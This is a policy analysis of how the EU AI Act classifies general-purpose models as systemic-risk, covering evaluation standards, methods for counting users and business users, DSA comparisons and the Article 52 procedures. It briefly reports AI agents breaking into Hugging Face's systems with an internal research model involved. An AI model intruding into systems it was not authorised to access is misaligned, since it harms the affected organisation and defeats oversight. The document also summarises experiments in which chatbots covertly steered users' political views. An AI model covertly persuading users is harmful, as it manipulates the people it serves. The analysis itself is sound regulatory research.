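A test can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Paskov and colleagues point out that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards. Even if the result were reproducible, it might reveal little about how people could misuse the model.

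They also warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, because evaluators would have to keep using methods that no longer worked. They proposed a standing taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date. It would sit within either the scientific panel or the advisory forum, a body of outside stakeholders that the Act also creates.

The EU has adopted parts of this idea. The code of practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the software for testing agents should help with portability. The scientific panel advises on evaluation methods, and one of its members, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, commented on the taskforce paper.

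However, no taskforce seems to be responsible for maintaining evaluation standards, and the code's general requirements leave a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose a provider reports that its model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and an expert appointed by the Commission gets the model to complete 30% with better tools and more attempts. Both tests could be valid and reproducible. Without an agreed rule on tools, attempts and time limits, the provider could argue that its figure was the right one to compare with a threshold.

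## Counting the users of a model

A model that does badly on every capability test can still have tens of millions of users. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model, but the Act doesn't specify how to count them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy, Nozza and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six JRC studies, proposes a method. The Commission does not seem to have adopted it.

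### Why the number of users could matter

Röttger and colleagues are mainly worried about bias. Chatbots influence which information people see and how it is framed. A slight slant that hardly matters in one answer could gradually change what a society believes if it is repeated in millions of conversations. For example, a model could argue against regulating AI whenever asked about it, use gender stereotypes in stories, treat American customs as the norm, or give misleading answers about climate change.

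A model can cause this kind of harm without being near the frontier and without anyone misusing it. Röttger and colleagues expect the harm to be less severe than what a very capable model could do, and they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they are almost certain that the harm is already happening, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

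The study leaves out risks from AI in general, such as lost jobs, because the Act regulates particular models. It also leaves out the importance of the settings where people use a model, so a model with 200 users who all run power stations would count as having almost no reach.

It is less clear that the extra duties for models with systemic risk would do much about bias. The four risks that the code of practice requires providers to assess all come from strong capabilities, and protecting a model from theft doesn't make it fairer. Röttger and colleagues, who worked from the code's third draft, argue that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias. For instance, a provider could include bias tests in its model report. But that draft listed discrimination and risks to democratic processes only as further risks to consider, so a provider might well leave them out.

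### Whether chatbots change people's opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this threat. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks without telling them, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

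The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the conversation.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the message, even though Velez and colleagues added features midway to encourage talk about economics. The message also had little effect on those who saw it. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time, and participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

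This is evidence against a slow build-up in each user, but a small effect can still add up across a population. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million users would be 100,000 people. However, the margin of error on that one point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to 370,000. Estimating the total effect therefore requires measuring the effect on each user as well as counting the users.

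The experiment could understate the risk, because the instruction to the chatbot was deliberately restrained and covered a single policy, while a biased model could slant its answers on many subjects. Users also raise political subjects themselves, which gives a model more opportunities to influence them. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

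The slant in this experiment came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes. Two apps can therefore use the same model and be slanted in opposite directions. Counting the model's users would then not show how many people each slant had reached.

Chatbots can also shift people's opinions without being told to. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 people in the US each talked to one of six well-known models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers on proposals about US politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though this includes shifts in opposite directions and some random variation.

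Two of the results complicate the case for counting each model's users separately. The six models had very similar effects, and if all the leading chatbots nudge people the same way, the effect on society depends on how many people use any of them. The shifts also tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier citizens' assemblies, where people heard from experts and discussed the same proposals. Some of the influence may therefore be good for users, so a regulator would need to test for bias as well as count users.

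The claim that a model can influence people without being at the frontier has better support. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, already an old model. Some of the chatbots had a hidden political slant. When Democrats planned a city budget with the conservative version, they moved about 8% of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, which found that very small models can be as persuasive as the largest ones after suitable training.

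### Who counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, and so does uploading a document for analysis or writing a program that sends requests to the model. Reading an AI-written article doesn't count, nor does seeing an AI-generated picture in an advertisement or having a spam filter sort one's email.

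The measure excludes indirect exposure because counting it would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, and the measure would no longer distinguish between models.

Excluding people who only read a model's output overlooks indirect exposure, which can also spread bias. If 50 people at a marketing agency use a model to write articles for five million readers, the model gains 50 users, but any slant in the text reaches all five million readers. One borderline case is a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its results. The people searching probably count as users, since the search is an input and the model responds to it, although many would not think of themselves as using a model.

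### Three ways of counting

The best way to count depends on how people get access to the model. Röttger and colleagues propose three measures, each of which counts only those who send more than *N* requests to a particular model within a period *T*:

| What the company counts | Why it can be too high | Why it can be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users of an app or website | One person has a work account and a private one | A family or a team shares an account |
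| Unique IP addresses, where no login is necessary | One person connects from home, from work and on a phone | Everyone in an office shares one address |
| Accounts that use the model's API | One company has several accounts | One account supplies an app with millions of users |

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. Röttger and colleagues consider IP addresses only slightly less reliable than registration for counting users. They mention that one person can have several addresses, which makes the count too high, but not that several people can share one, which makes it too low.

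The API count has the largest potential error. If a company builds a popular app on someone else's model, the model's developer may see only one account. Counting requests wouldn't help, because a single user can send thousands. Counting API keys, the passwords that programs use, wouldn't help either, because one user can create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model. The proposed solution is to keep the API count but also have the company that runs the app report how many users it has.

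Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for *T*. They leave *N* open but want it above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. The choice of *N* can change the count a lot. Suppose 5 million people use an app in a month, of whom 2 million ask one question, 1 million ask between two and five, and 2 million ask more. With *N* = 1 the app has 3 million users, and with *N* = 5 it has 2 million.

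### Why the study rejects public data and surveys

Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model, searched for its name or mentioned it on social media. Röttger and colleagues reject all such figures because they measure popularity rather than use. One company can download a model once and offer it to a million people, while automated software can download it thousands of times without anyone using it. The figures also don't show how many users are in the EU or when a model's use falls. Developers could easily manipulate some of them, and download counts don't exist for models that can't be downloaded.

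A survey would avoid relying on companies, but most people don't know which model they are using. They know they use ChatGPT, but the EU would need to know whether it was running a specific model such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A regulator would also have to question a large sample every month. Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) explains that the EU's existing survey covered around 330,000 people in 2025 and asked about tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, not about models. The survey's results come out once a year.

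The study concludes that only the companies offering a model can count its users accurately. It calls these companies "providers", even when someone else developed the model. Amazon, for example, offers Claude, and the cloud company Replicate offers Meta's Llama models. In the AI Act, a provider is normally the company that developed the model, so "host" is a clearer word for a company that offers a model to users.

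### The reporting scheme

The scheme has four steps:

1. Each month, a host counts everyone who sent more than *N* requests to any of its general-purpose models. If the total is below a reporting threshold, it doesn't have to report anything.
2. A host above the threshold sends the regulator a file with one line for each model and a column for each of the three counts.
3. The regulator adds up all the counts for each model.
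4. It compares each total with a second, much higher threshold, the trigger. Above the trigger, reach becomes a relevant factor in judging the model's systemic risk.

Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of hosts. They prefer this to a threshold based on revenue or staff, because a small start-up can have many users. Once a host passed the threshold, it would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below it.

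The trigger would probably be in the millions, since Röttger and colleagues want it to catch only the most widely used models. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI publishes this figure under a different law, and it covers a feature that may run on several models. But it suggests that the main models behind the most popular chatbots would easily pass a trigger of a few million, so the difficult cases would be less famous models.

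Nobody can set either threshold well yet, because there is little public information on how many users each model has, especially in the EU. The study therefore suggests that hosts start reporting several months before the thresholds have any consequences. The regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that covers, for example, 90% of all use or the 100 largest hosts. This order is sensible, although for those first months the regulator would need a provisional threshold or many hosts to report voluntarily.

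### A worked example

A developer offers one model through an app, a web page that needs no login, and an API. Another company has built a second app on the API. In one month, the regulator receives these counts for people in the EU:

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Registered users of the developer's app | 4,000,000 |
| IP addresses on the web page | 900,000 |
| API accounts | 20,000 |
| Registered users of the second app | 1,500,000 |
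| **Reported total** | **6,420,000** |

Some people are in the table twice. Suppose 600,000 people use both apps, and 300,000 of the addresses on the web page belong to people who also have an account. If there are no other duplicates, the number of people is:

6.42 million − 0.6 million − 0.3 million = 5.52 million

The reported total is 0.9 million too high, an overcount of about 16%. The model would exceed a threshold of 6 million on the reported figure but not on the true one.

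### How much double counting matters

Röttger and colleagues recognise that their scheme would count some people twice. They write, without giving data, that the overall effect "seems negligible".

They are right about one source of duplicates. The second company appears once as an API account and again through its users, but all 20,000 API accounts together make up only 0.3% of the total. People who use several services are a bigger problem, as a simple equation shows:

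reported total = number of people × average number of times each person appears

In the example, each person appears 1.16 times on average, which gives the 16% overcount. Double counting is negligible only if very few people reach the same model in more than one way. In the worst case for these figures, everyone counted elsewhere in the table would also have an account with the first app. The true number would then be 4 million, and the reported total would be about 60% too high.

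Setting a higher trigger would not fully correct for the error, because the error differs between models. A model available only in one app with a compulsory login would have almost no duplicates, while an open model that 20 companies host could have a great many. The same trigger would then be stricter for the open model, although one aim of the study is to avoid burdening some types of model more than others.

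Real figures also give some reason for caution about user counts. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that a third of the people surveyed in the EU in 2025 had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months. That is about 110 million of the roughly 330 million people in the EU aged 16 to 74, the survey's age range. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature alone had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU.

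One feature of one product therefore seemed to have more users than all such tools combined. Double counting could partly explain this. The survey also asked only about using AI to create content, so people who used ChatGPT just to look things up may have answered no.

Hosts could remove duplicates by comparing their lists of users, but they would have to exchange personal data. It would be better for the regulator to survey people once or twice a year about which apps they use, and estimate the overlap from their answers. People know which apps they use, even if they may not know which model. The estimate would matter only for models near the trigger. A model with a reported total of 50 million users would pass a trigger of 6 million whatever the overlap.

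### Products with several models, and new versions

Many products offer more than one model, and some choose a model automatically for each question. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment used both DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The host can record which model answered each question, so it can report a person who used both models as a user of each.

The limit *N* can exclude regular users of a product that uses several models. Someone who sends 12 requests in a month, four to each of three models, is a fairly regular user of the product, but if *N* is 5, that person doesn't count as a user of any of the three. A low *N* would reduce this problem. A model can also get a very large reach without any user choosing it, if a product sends all its easy questions to that model because it is small and cheap.

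Frequent new versions make a model's users harder to count. Röttger and colleagues treat a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as the unit to count. If a company with 6 million users ran four versions of a model side by side, each for a quarter of them, each version would have 1.5 million users. None would reach a trigger of 5 million, even if all four had the same bias. But adding up the users of each version can count the same person twice. If the company replaced one version with another halfway through the month and everyone used both, the sum would be 12 million.

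The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later updates as part of the same model, which suggests that users are better counted per model than per version. A host could count each person once across all versions. Outsiders could not calculate that figure from separate totals for each version, so the reporting instructions would have to require it.

### Agents and privately hosted models

Counting people is a poor way to measure how much AI agents do. A company might run 1,000 agents through one API account, and the model would gain only one user. If the agents answer emails from a million customers, those customers arguably interact with the model, because they write to it and it replies. But none of the three measures would include them, because they have no account with the host and the host never sees their IP addresses. If the agents write to people who never contacted the company,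 those people are only indirectly exposed to the model and don't count as users.

The users of open models are hard to count for a different reason. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer can't know how many people use it. Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because they expect few such users and consider it impractical to make them report. They want to include companies that run a model privately for their employees.

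Many of those companies would be below the reporting threshold, though. If the threshold were 5,000 users and 500 companies each ran the same open model for 4,000 employees, the total would omit 2 million users. That could determine whether the model reached a trigger of only a few million. Röttger and colleagues expect the largest hosts to serve most of the users, which would make the gap small, but this is also a guess until somebody collects the figures.

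The study doesn't discuss models that run on people's phones or laptops as part of an app. The app's maker might have millions of users but receive none of their requests. To count those users, the maker would have to make the app report how often each person used the model, which many people would dislike.

### Whether the EU can require the reports

Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the Act allows the EU to require such reports. The Commission can ask a provider for information under Article 91, but that power has at least three limits. Without a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the Commission can request information only to check compliance, whereas a user count would mainly help it decide whether to designate a model. Article 91 also works through individual requests, while the scheme needs a file every month. Finally, the power applies to providers as the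 Act defines them, so it might not reach a company that only hosts someone else's model.

Annex XIII lists the number of "registered end-users" as a criterion, which doesn't include people who use a web page without logging in. The Commission might still consider these people under the separate criterion of impact on the EU's internal market.

Even without a new legal duty, the AI Office could ask the largest developers for their own figures and invite the largest hosts to volunteer theirs. This would work fairly well for a model that people use mostly through its developer's products. In the worked example, the developer alone would report 4.92 million users, about 11% below the true figure. For an open model that its developer doesn't host, the developer would have no users to report.

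## Reach across businesses and the internal market

Annex XIII contains the AI Act's only numerical threshold for reach. In the wording reproduced by Holistic AI, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it has been "made available" to 10,000 or more "registered business users" established in the EU. This presumption is not enough to classify a model, because the Commission still has to consider the other criteria.

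The same number appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. But that law counts only businesses that were active during the year, and it also requires 45 million monthly end-users. The AI Act's presumption has neither condition, so it is much easier to meet.

### What the words could mean

The AI Act doesn't define "registered" or "business user", and the Commission does not seem to have published an interpretation.

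A company with an API account is the simplest case, because it has registered with the developer and can use the model. But a firm with 300 employee accounts could count once or 300 times. Once is the more natural reading, since "established" describes companies rather than their employees. A freelancer is probably a business user too, but a public hospital or a ministry might not be. An employee who uses a private account at work will look like a consumer.

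Reach is harder to measure on cloud marketplaces. Suppose 50,000 EU firms have accounts with a cloud company that offers many developers' models. Of these firms, 3,000 have switched on a particular model and 800 used it last month. Read literally, "made available" could cover all 50,000, and the model would meet the presumption on the day it joined the marketplace. So would every other model there, however obscure, which would make the presumption useless. Counting the 3,000 makes more sense, because those firms at least chose the model.

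A downloadable model could have no registered users. Some developers ask for a name and email address before a download, but a company can then install the model in ten offices or never use it.

Another question is whether to count the business customers of products built on a model. If an accounting-software company adds an assistant built on the model to a product with 20,000 business customers, those customers have registered with the software company, not with the model's developer. It would be odd to ignore them, because the presumption is supposed to measure impact on the market.

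The wording also has no time limit. A business that signed up two years ago and left after a week has still had the model "made available" to it, so a literal count can never fall.

### How low the threshold is

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The survey covers firms with at least ten staff, and Eurostat (2025) puts their number at about 1.53 million:

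0.20 × 1.53 million ≈ 306,000 firms

To reach 10,000 firms, a model therefore needs about 3.3% of the EU firms that use AI. Some of those firms use only specialised AI, such as software that inspects parts in a factory. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the most common use of AI was analysing written language, at 11.8% of all EU firms, or about 181,000. Even if these were the only possible customers, the model would need just 5.5% of them.

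The threshold gets easier to reach as more firms adopt AI. In 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, 7.7% of firms used AI, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. With the same total number of firms, the threshold of 10,000 would then have been about 8.5% of those using AI. The EU-wide figures for 2026 are due in December, but those for Germany and Finland already show a steep rise. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that Germany's share went from 26% to 37% in a year. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports an increase of 17 points. If the EU share rose by 11 points, as Germany's did, about 474,000 firms would be using AI and the threshold would be 2.1% of them.

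Many countries exclude firms with fewer than ten staff from the survey. Those firms could also be registered business users, so the threshold is even easier to reach for a cheap product that freelancers and small shops buy.

The threshold is not low for every model, though. About 46,000 firms in the survey population, or 3%, have 250 or more staff. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports that around 55% of large firms use AI, which is about 25,000 firms. A developer that sold only to large companies would need about 40% of those AI-using firms as customers to reach 10,000. It could therefore be the leading supplier to Europe's biggest employers and still fall below the threshold, while a modest writing assistant with 10,000 freelance customers would meet it.

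A registered business may also use the model very little. In a Eurobarometer survey from October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", which includes software that schedules work. Most of them called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

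### How the EU counts users of online services

The EU already has a working method for counting users under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines. Every platform and search engine, apart from the smallest companies' platforms, must publish its "average monthly active recipients" in the EU at least once every six months. If a service reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate it as very large, which brings extra duties. The same proportion of EU firms with at least ten staff would be 153,000, about 15 times the AI Act's figure.

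The rules are in the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which gives its staff's views and doesn't bind the Commission:

- On a platform, anyone who sees its content counts, even without an account. So do traders and advertisers.
- On a search engine, only people who submit a query and see the results count.
- A company should count each person once, whatever mix of apps, websites and devices that person uses, but it may not track people to achieve this.
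- It can leave out bots if it has the technical means to identify them.

The table compares this with the criteria in Annex XIII.

| | AI Act, Annex XIII | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the count | A model | A service |
| Who counts | Registered businesses and registered end-users, separately | Active people and organisations, registered or not |
| Period | None | Monthly average over six months |
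| Threshold | 10,000 businesses, none for end-users | 45 million |
| Regular publication | Not required | At least every six months |

The DSA method is better in that it measures activity and its figure can fall when people leave. But it combines businesses and consumers into one total, so it would not produce the number required for the AI Act's presumption.

The guidance is also not entirely clear about the period. It describes a monthly average but also refers to everyone who used the service at least once in the previous six months. Suppose 30 million people use a service every month, and another 60 million each use it in only one of the six months, spread evenly. The monthly average is 40 million, which is below the threshold, but 90 million people used the service at least once, which is twice the threshold.

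The Commission charges very large services a supervisory fee that depends on their user numbers. The EU's General Court annulled fee decisions for 2023 because, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission had set out its counting method in the individual decisions when it should have used a delegated act, the legal form for supplementing a law. The companies still had to pay, and the General Court kept the decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the procedure. Garot argues in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the case law should oblige the Commission to use a single method for publication, designation and fees.

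The ruling concerns a different law, but the Commission would be wise to take it into account. The AI Act allows the Commission to specify the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. A definition of "registered business user" adopted that way would be much harder to challenge than one that first appeared in a decision about a particular model.

### ChatGPT's figures

OpenAI publishes a DSA user figure for ChatGPT's search feature. The two earliest figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Verfassungsblog, the fourth from Search Engine Journal and the latest from OpenAI.

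| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure is more than four times the threshold. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security.

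The decision came more than ten months after OpenAI disclosed a figure far above 45 million, because the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a search engine. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman was still saying in April that language models needed a "case-by-case" analysis. A dispute over what counts as a registered business user could similarly delay a decision under the AI Act.

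Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but the DSA designation concerns ChatGPT as a service. It doesn't give any of OpenAI's models systemic-risk status under the AI Act.

### Why a count for a service is not a count for a model

OpenAI states that its figure is solely for DSA compliance and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. A regulator has good reasons to follow that advice.

The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web and everyone who uses OpenAI's models through other companies' products. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls ChatGPT's search users "only a slice" of its users in the EU. However, a service may divide its users among several models, so its total can be far higher than the number who use any one of them.

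Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. Its small model answers at least one question for 95 million of them, and its most capable model does so for 30 million. The small model also runs inside another company's app with 20 million users, 5 million of whom are already counted in the 95 million. The small model then has 95 + 20 − 5 = 110 million users and the capable one has 30 million, so the chatbot's published figure of 100 million is too low for the small model and too high for the capable one.

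The mismatch would be worse for a social network with a built-in assistant. Everyone who sees content on a platform counts toward its DSA total, so the total would include millions of people who had never opened the assistant.

The company running the service would have to supply a separate count for each model, much as the JRC's experts propose. The DSA might help indirectly because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, the designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study the risks of its service. OpenAI's duty to provide this data starts to apply in January 2027, and researchers could perhaps request figures for each model.

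### What user numbers miss

Two models with the same number of users can differ in their importance to the EU economy. One might have five million users in a single chatbot, while the other has five million spread over 2,000 products, including payroll software, customer-service tools and translation programs. If the second model developed a serious fault, the companies behind all 2,000 products would have to repair them or switch models at the same time.

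Nobody seems to publish the number of products built on each commercial model. Model developers know their API customers but not always what those customers build, and one customer may build several products with a single account. For open models, the website Hugging Face lists adapted versions published there. That list shows how popular a model is among the people who build with it, but it includes many experiments that never became products and omits versions kept private. The Act's planned database of high-risk AI systems could help if each entry named the underlying model.

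Market concentration affects how easily companies could switch. Competition authorities often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

index = (share of model 1)² + (share of model 2)² + …

If four models have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all use, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. With ten models that have equal shares, it would be 0.10. The shares should measure use, such as requests or spending, because many firms use several models, so shares of users would add up to more than 100%.

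The EU can't calculate this index from its own statistics. Eurostat's published data show what kinds of AI businesses use but don't identify the models, and the DSA figure covers one feature of one product. A market-wide index could also miss a sector's dependence on one model. For example, a model with 2% of all business use might still power most of the software that hospitals use to summarise patient records.

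Critical uses are the hardest to see in the existing data. Eurostat's survey leaves out the financial sector, which was optional from 2011 to 2013 and dropped afterwards. It also leaves out health care, because it covers only the sectors from manufacturing to administrative services. It publishes figures for energy and water supply and for transport, but a power company that uses a chatbot to draft press releases counts as an AI user in the same way as one that uses a model to help run the grid.

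The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the financial sector's computer systems, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors could use these registers to look for dependence on one model developer, although an entry may name only the company whose software contains the model. Health care has no equivalent EU-wide register. The AI Office could start with a small survey of hospitals and their software suppliers, since a few hundred answers would be more useful for assessing dependence than a precise count of chatbot users. The survey could ask which models they use and what would stop working if one became unavailable.

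### Models used only inside a company

A very capable model can have almost no reach. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and lets only its own researchers use it. The model has no registered business users or end-users outside the company, but its training compute is five times the threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

Whether the Act applies depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may still be covered. Recital 97 of the Act partly supports this. It exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service offered to others and the use doesn't affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses are covered.

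A model that only summarises a company's meetings would be exempt. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to assess loan applications would have a much weaker case for exemption, because the model would affect applicants' rights and help provide a service.

A model that a developer uses internally to build its next model is a difficult case. The developer could argue that this is research, which the Act excludes before a model reaches the market, and that customers receive only the next model. A regulator could reply that the internal model is essential for making the product. That reply gets stronger as AI does more of the development work. A model that designed the training method and generated most of the data would fit the word "essential" much better than one that wrote a few test scripts.

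A model without outside users can still pose risks outside the company that develops it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to the OpenAI report that Andrš quotes. The AI Office could not have found that model by counting users. Unless the developer reports such a model, the Office may first learn of it from a whistleblower or an incident.

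## From measurements to a systemic-risk classification

Training compute is the only measure of a model that has an automatic legal effect. Benchmark scores, safety tests and user counts matter when a provider or the Commission uses them as evidence under Article 52 of the AI Act, which governs how a model gains or loses the systemic-risk classification.

### Notification and the provider's exception

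The provider normally starts the classification process. Article 52 of the AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model acquiring high-impact capabilities, or of it becoming known that the model will. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model is enough to trigger this duty.

Under Article 51, every model with high-impact capabilities has systemic-risk status, even without a decision by the Commission. A provider that reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has the extra duties even if the Commission doesn't reply.

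With its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception because, "due to its specific characteristics", it poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company trains a video generator with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It could argue that the model can't write code, answer questions about chemistry or work as an agent, so most of the risks don't arise. The Commission might reply that realistic fake videos are useful for manipulating people on a large scale. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the higher tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't mention suspending the provider's duties in the meantime.

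A provider's most obvious argument for the exception is that its model used a lot of compute but turned out mediocre. The wording doesn't fit this argument well, because read literally, it covers models that have high-impact capabilities but pose no systemic risk. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider that disproves the capabilities should also have disproved the risk.

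Timing is a bigger problem. A provider often knows months before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold, and it has to submit its arguments with the notification. With no finished model to test, it has to rely on forecasts or on results from smaller models. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Article 52 doesn't mention a second chance to submit arguments, but it doesn't forbid the Commission from considering later evidence. It would be sensible for the Commission to accept test results when training ends.

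A provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has to judge for itself whether the model matches the most advanced ones, because the EU has adopted no official test. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes the broader criticism that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' safety decisions visible without dictating them.

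### Designation, alerts and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model with systemic risk if it learns of one that it was not notified about. It can also designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In these cases the Commission has to justify the classification, whereas a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to argue against it.

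The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it has gathered itself. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority, currently 31 of the panel's 60 members. The Commission may then choose to investigate after informing the board of member-state representatives.

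Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send an alert because a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or because it meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. Article 52 refers only to the first kind of alert, although the second seems more relevant to designation. This mismatch probably matters little, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

In the summer of 2025, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to investigate models until its enforcement powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for most of the year before enforcement began. The Commission's press release about the start of enforcement in August 2026 says the panel had only "recently held its first meeting".

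A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. These could include a large fall in the number of users or a test showing that a software update had removed a dangerous ability. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September. If the Commission then refused on 1 November, the provider could not apply again until 1 May 2028.

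Article 52 gives no such right to the provider of a model that entered the tier by exceeding the compute threshold. That provider can argue for an exception when it notifies the Commission, but the article includes no procedure for leaving the tier later.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have designated any model as having systemic risk. It must publish a list of such models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list seems to exist. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, mentions no designation, and the Commission's page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert.

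Some models almost certainly have the status anyway, because those above the compute threshold don't need a designation. In August, the AI Office sent extra questions to the providers of such models, so it must have a working list. Without a public list, a company that builds on a model can't easily check whether the model's provider has the extra duties.

### What a delegated act can change

The Commission can change several of the classification rules by delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. Article 51, as published on Holistic AI's site, covers the first two rows of the table, and Article 52 covers the third.

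| Rule | Can a delegated act change it? |
|---|---|
| The threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Yes, and the Commission must do so "when necessary" |
| Benchmarks and indicators of high-impact capabilities | Yes, on the same terms |
| The criteria in Annex XIII | Yes, if the Commission chooses |
| The definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk | No |

A delegated act could therefore make the combined benchmark score official, name a reference model or define a "registered business user", but it could not redefine systemic risk to include every widely used model.

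The Digital Omnibus from the European Parliament and Council restates the procedure. The Commission's power over these rules runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. After the Commission notifies them of a delegated act, they have three months to block it, and either can extend that period by another three. The act enters into force earlier only if both say they won't object.

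This procedure is too slow for the updates every six months that Hobbhahn and colleagues want. If Parliament or the Council used the full objection period each time, a new threshold would take effect just as the next revision was due. Drafting and consultation before notification would add to the delay.

The Commission could avoid this by putting a formula in the delegated act, such as one that sets the threshold a fixed distance below the best score. The AI Office could then publish the updated threshold twice a year. The General Court's ruling on the Digital Services Act fees suggests that the formula itself would have to be in the act.

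### Compute and capability on the same models

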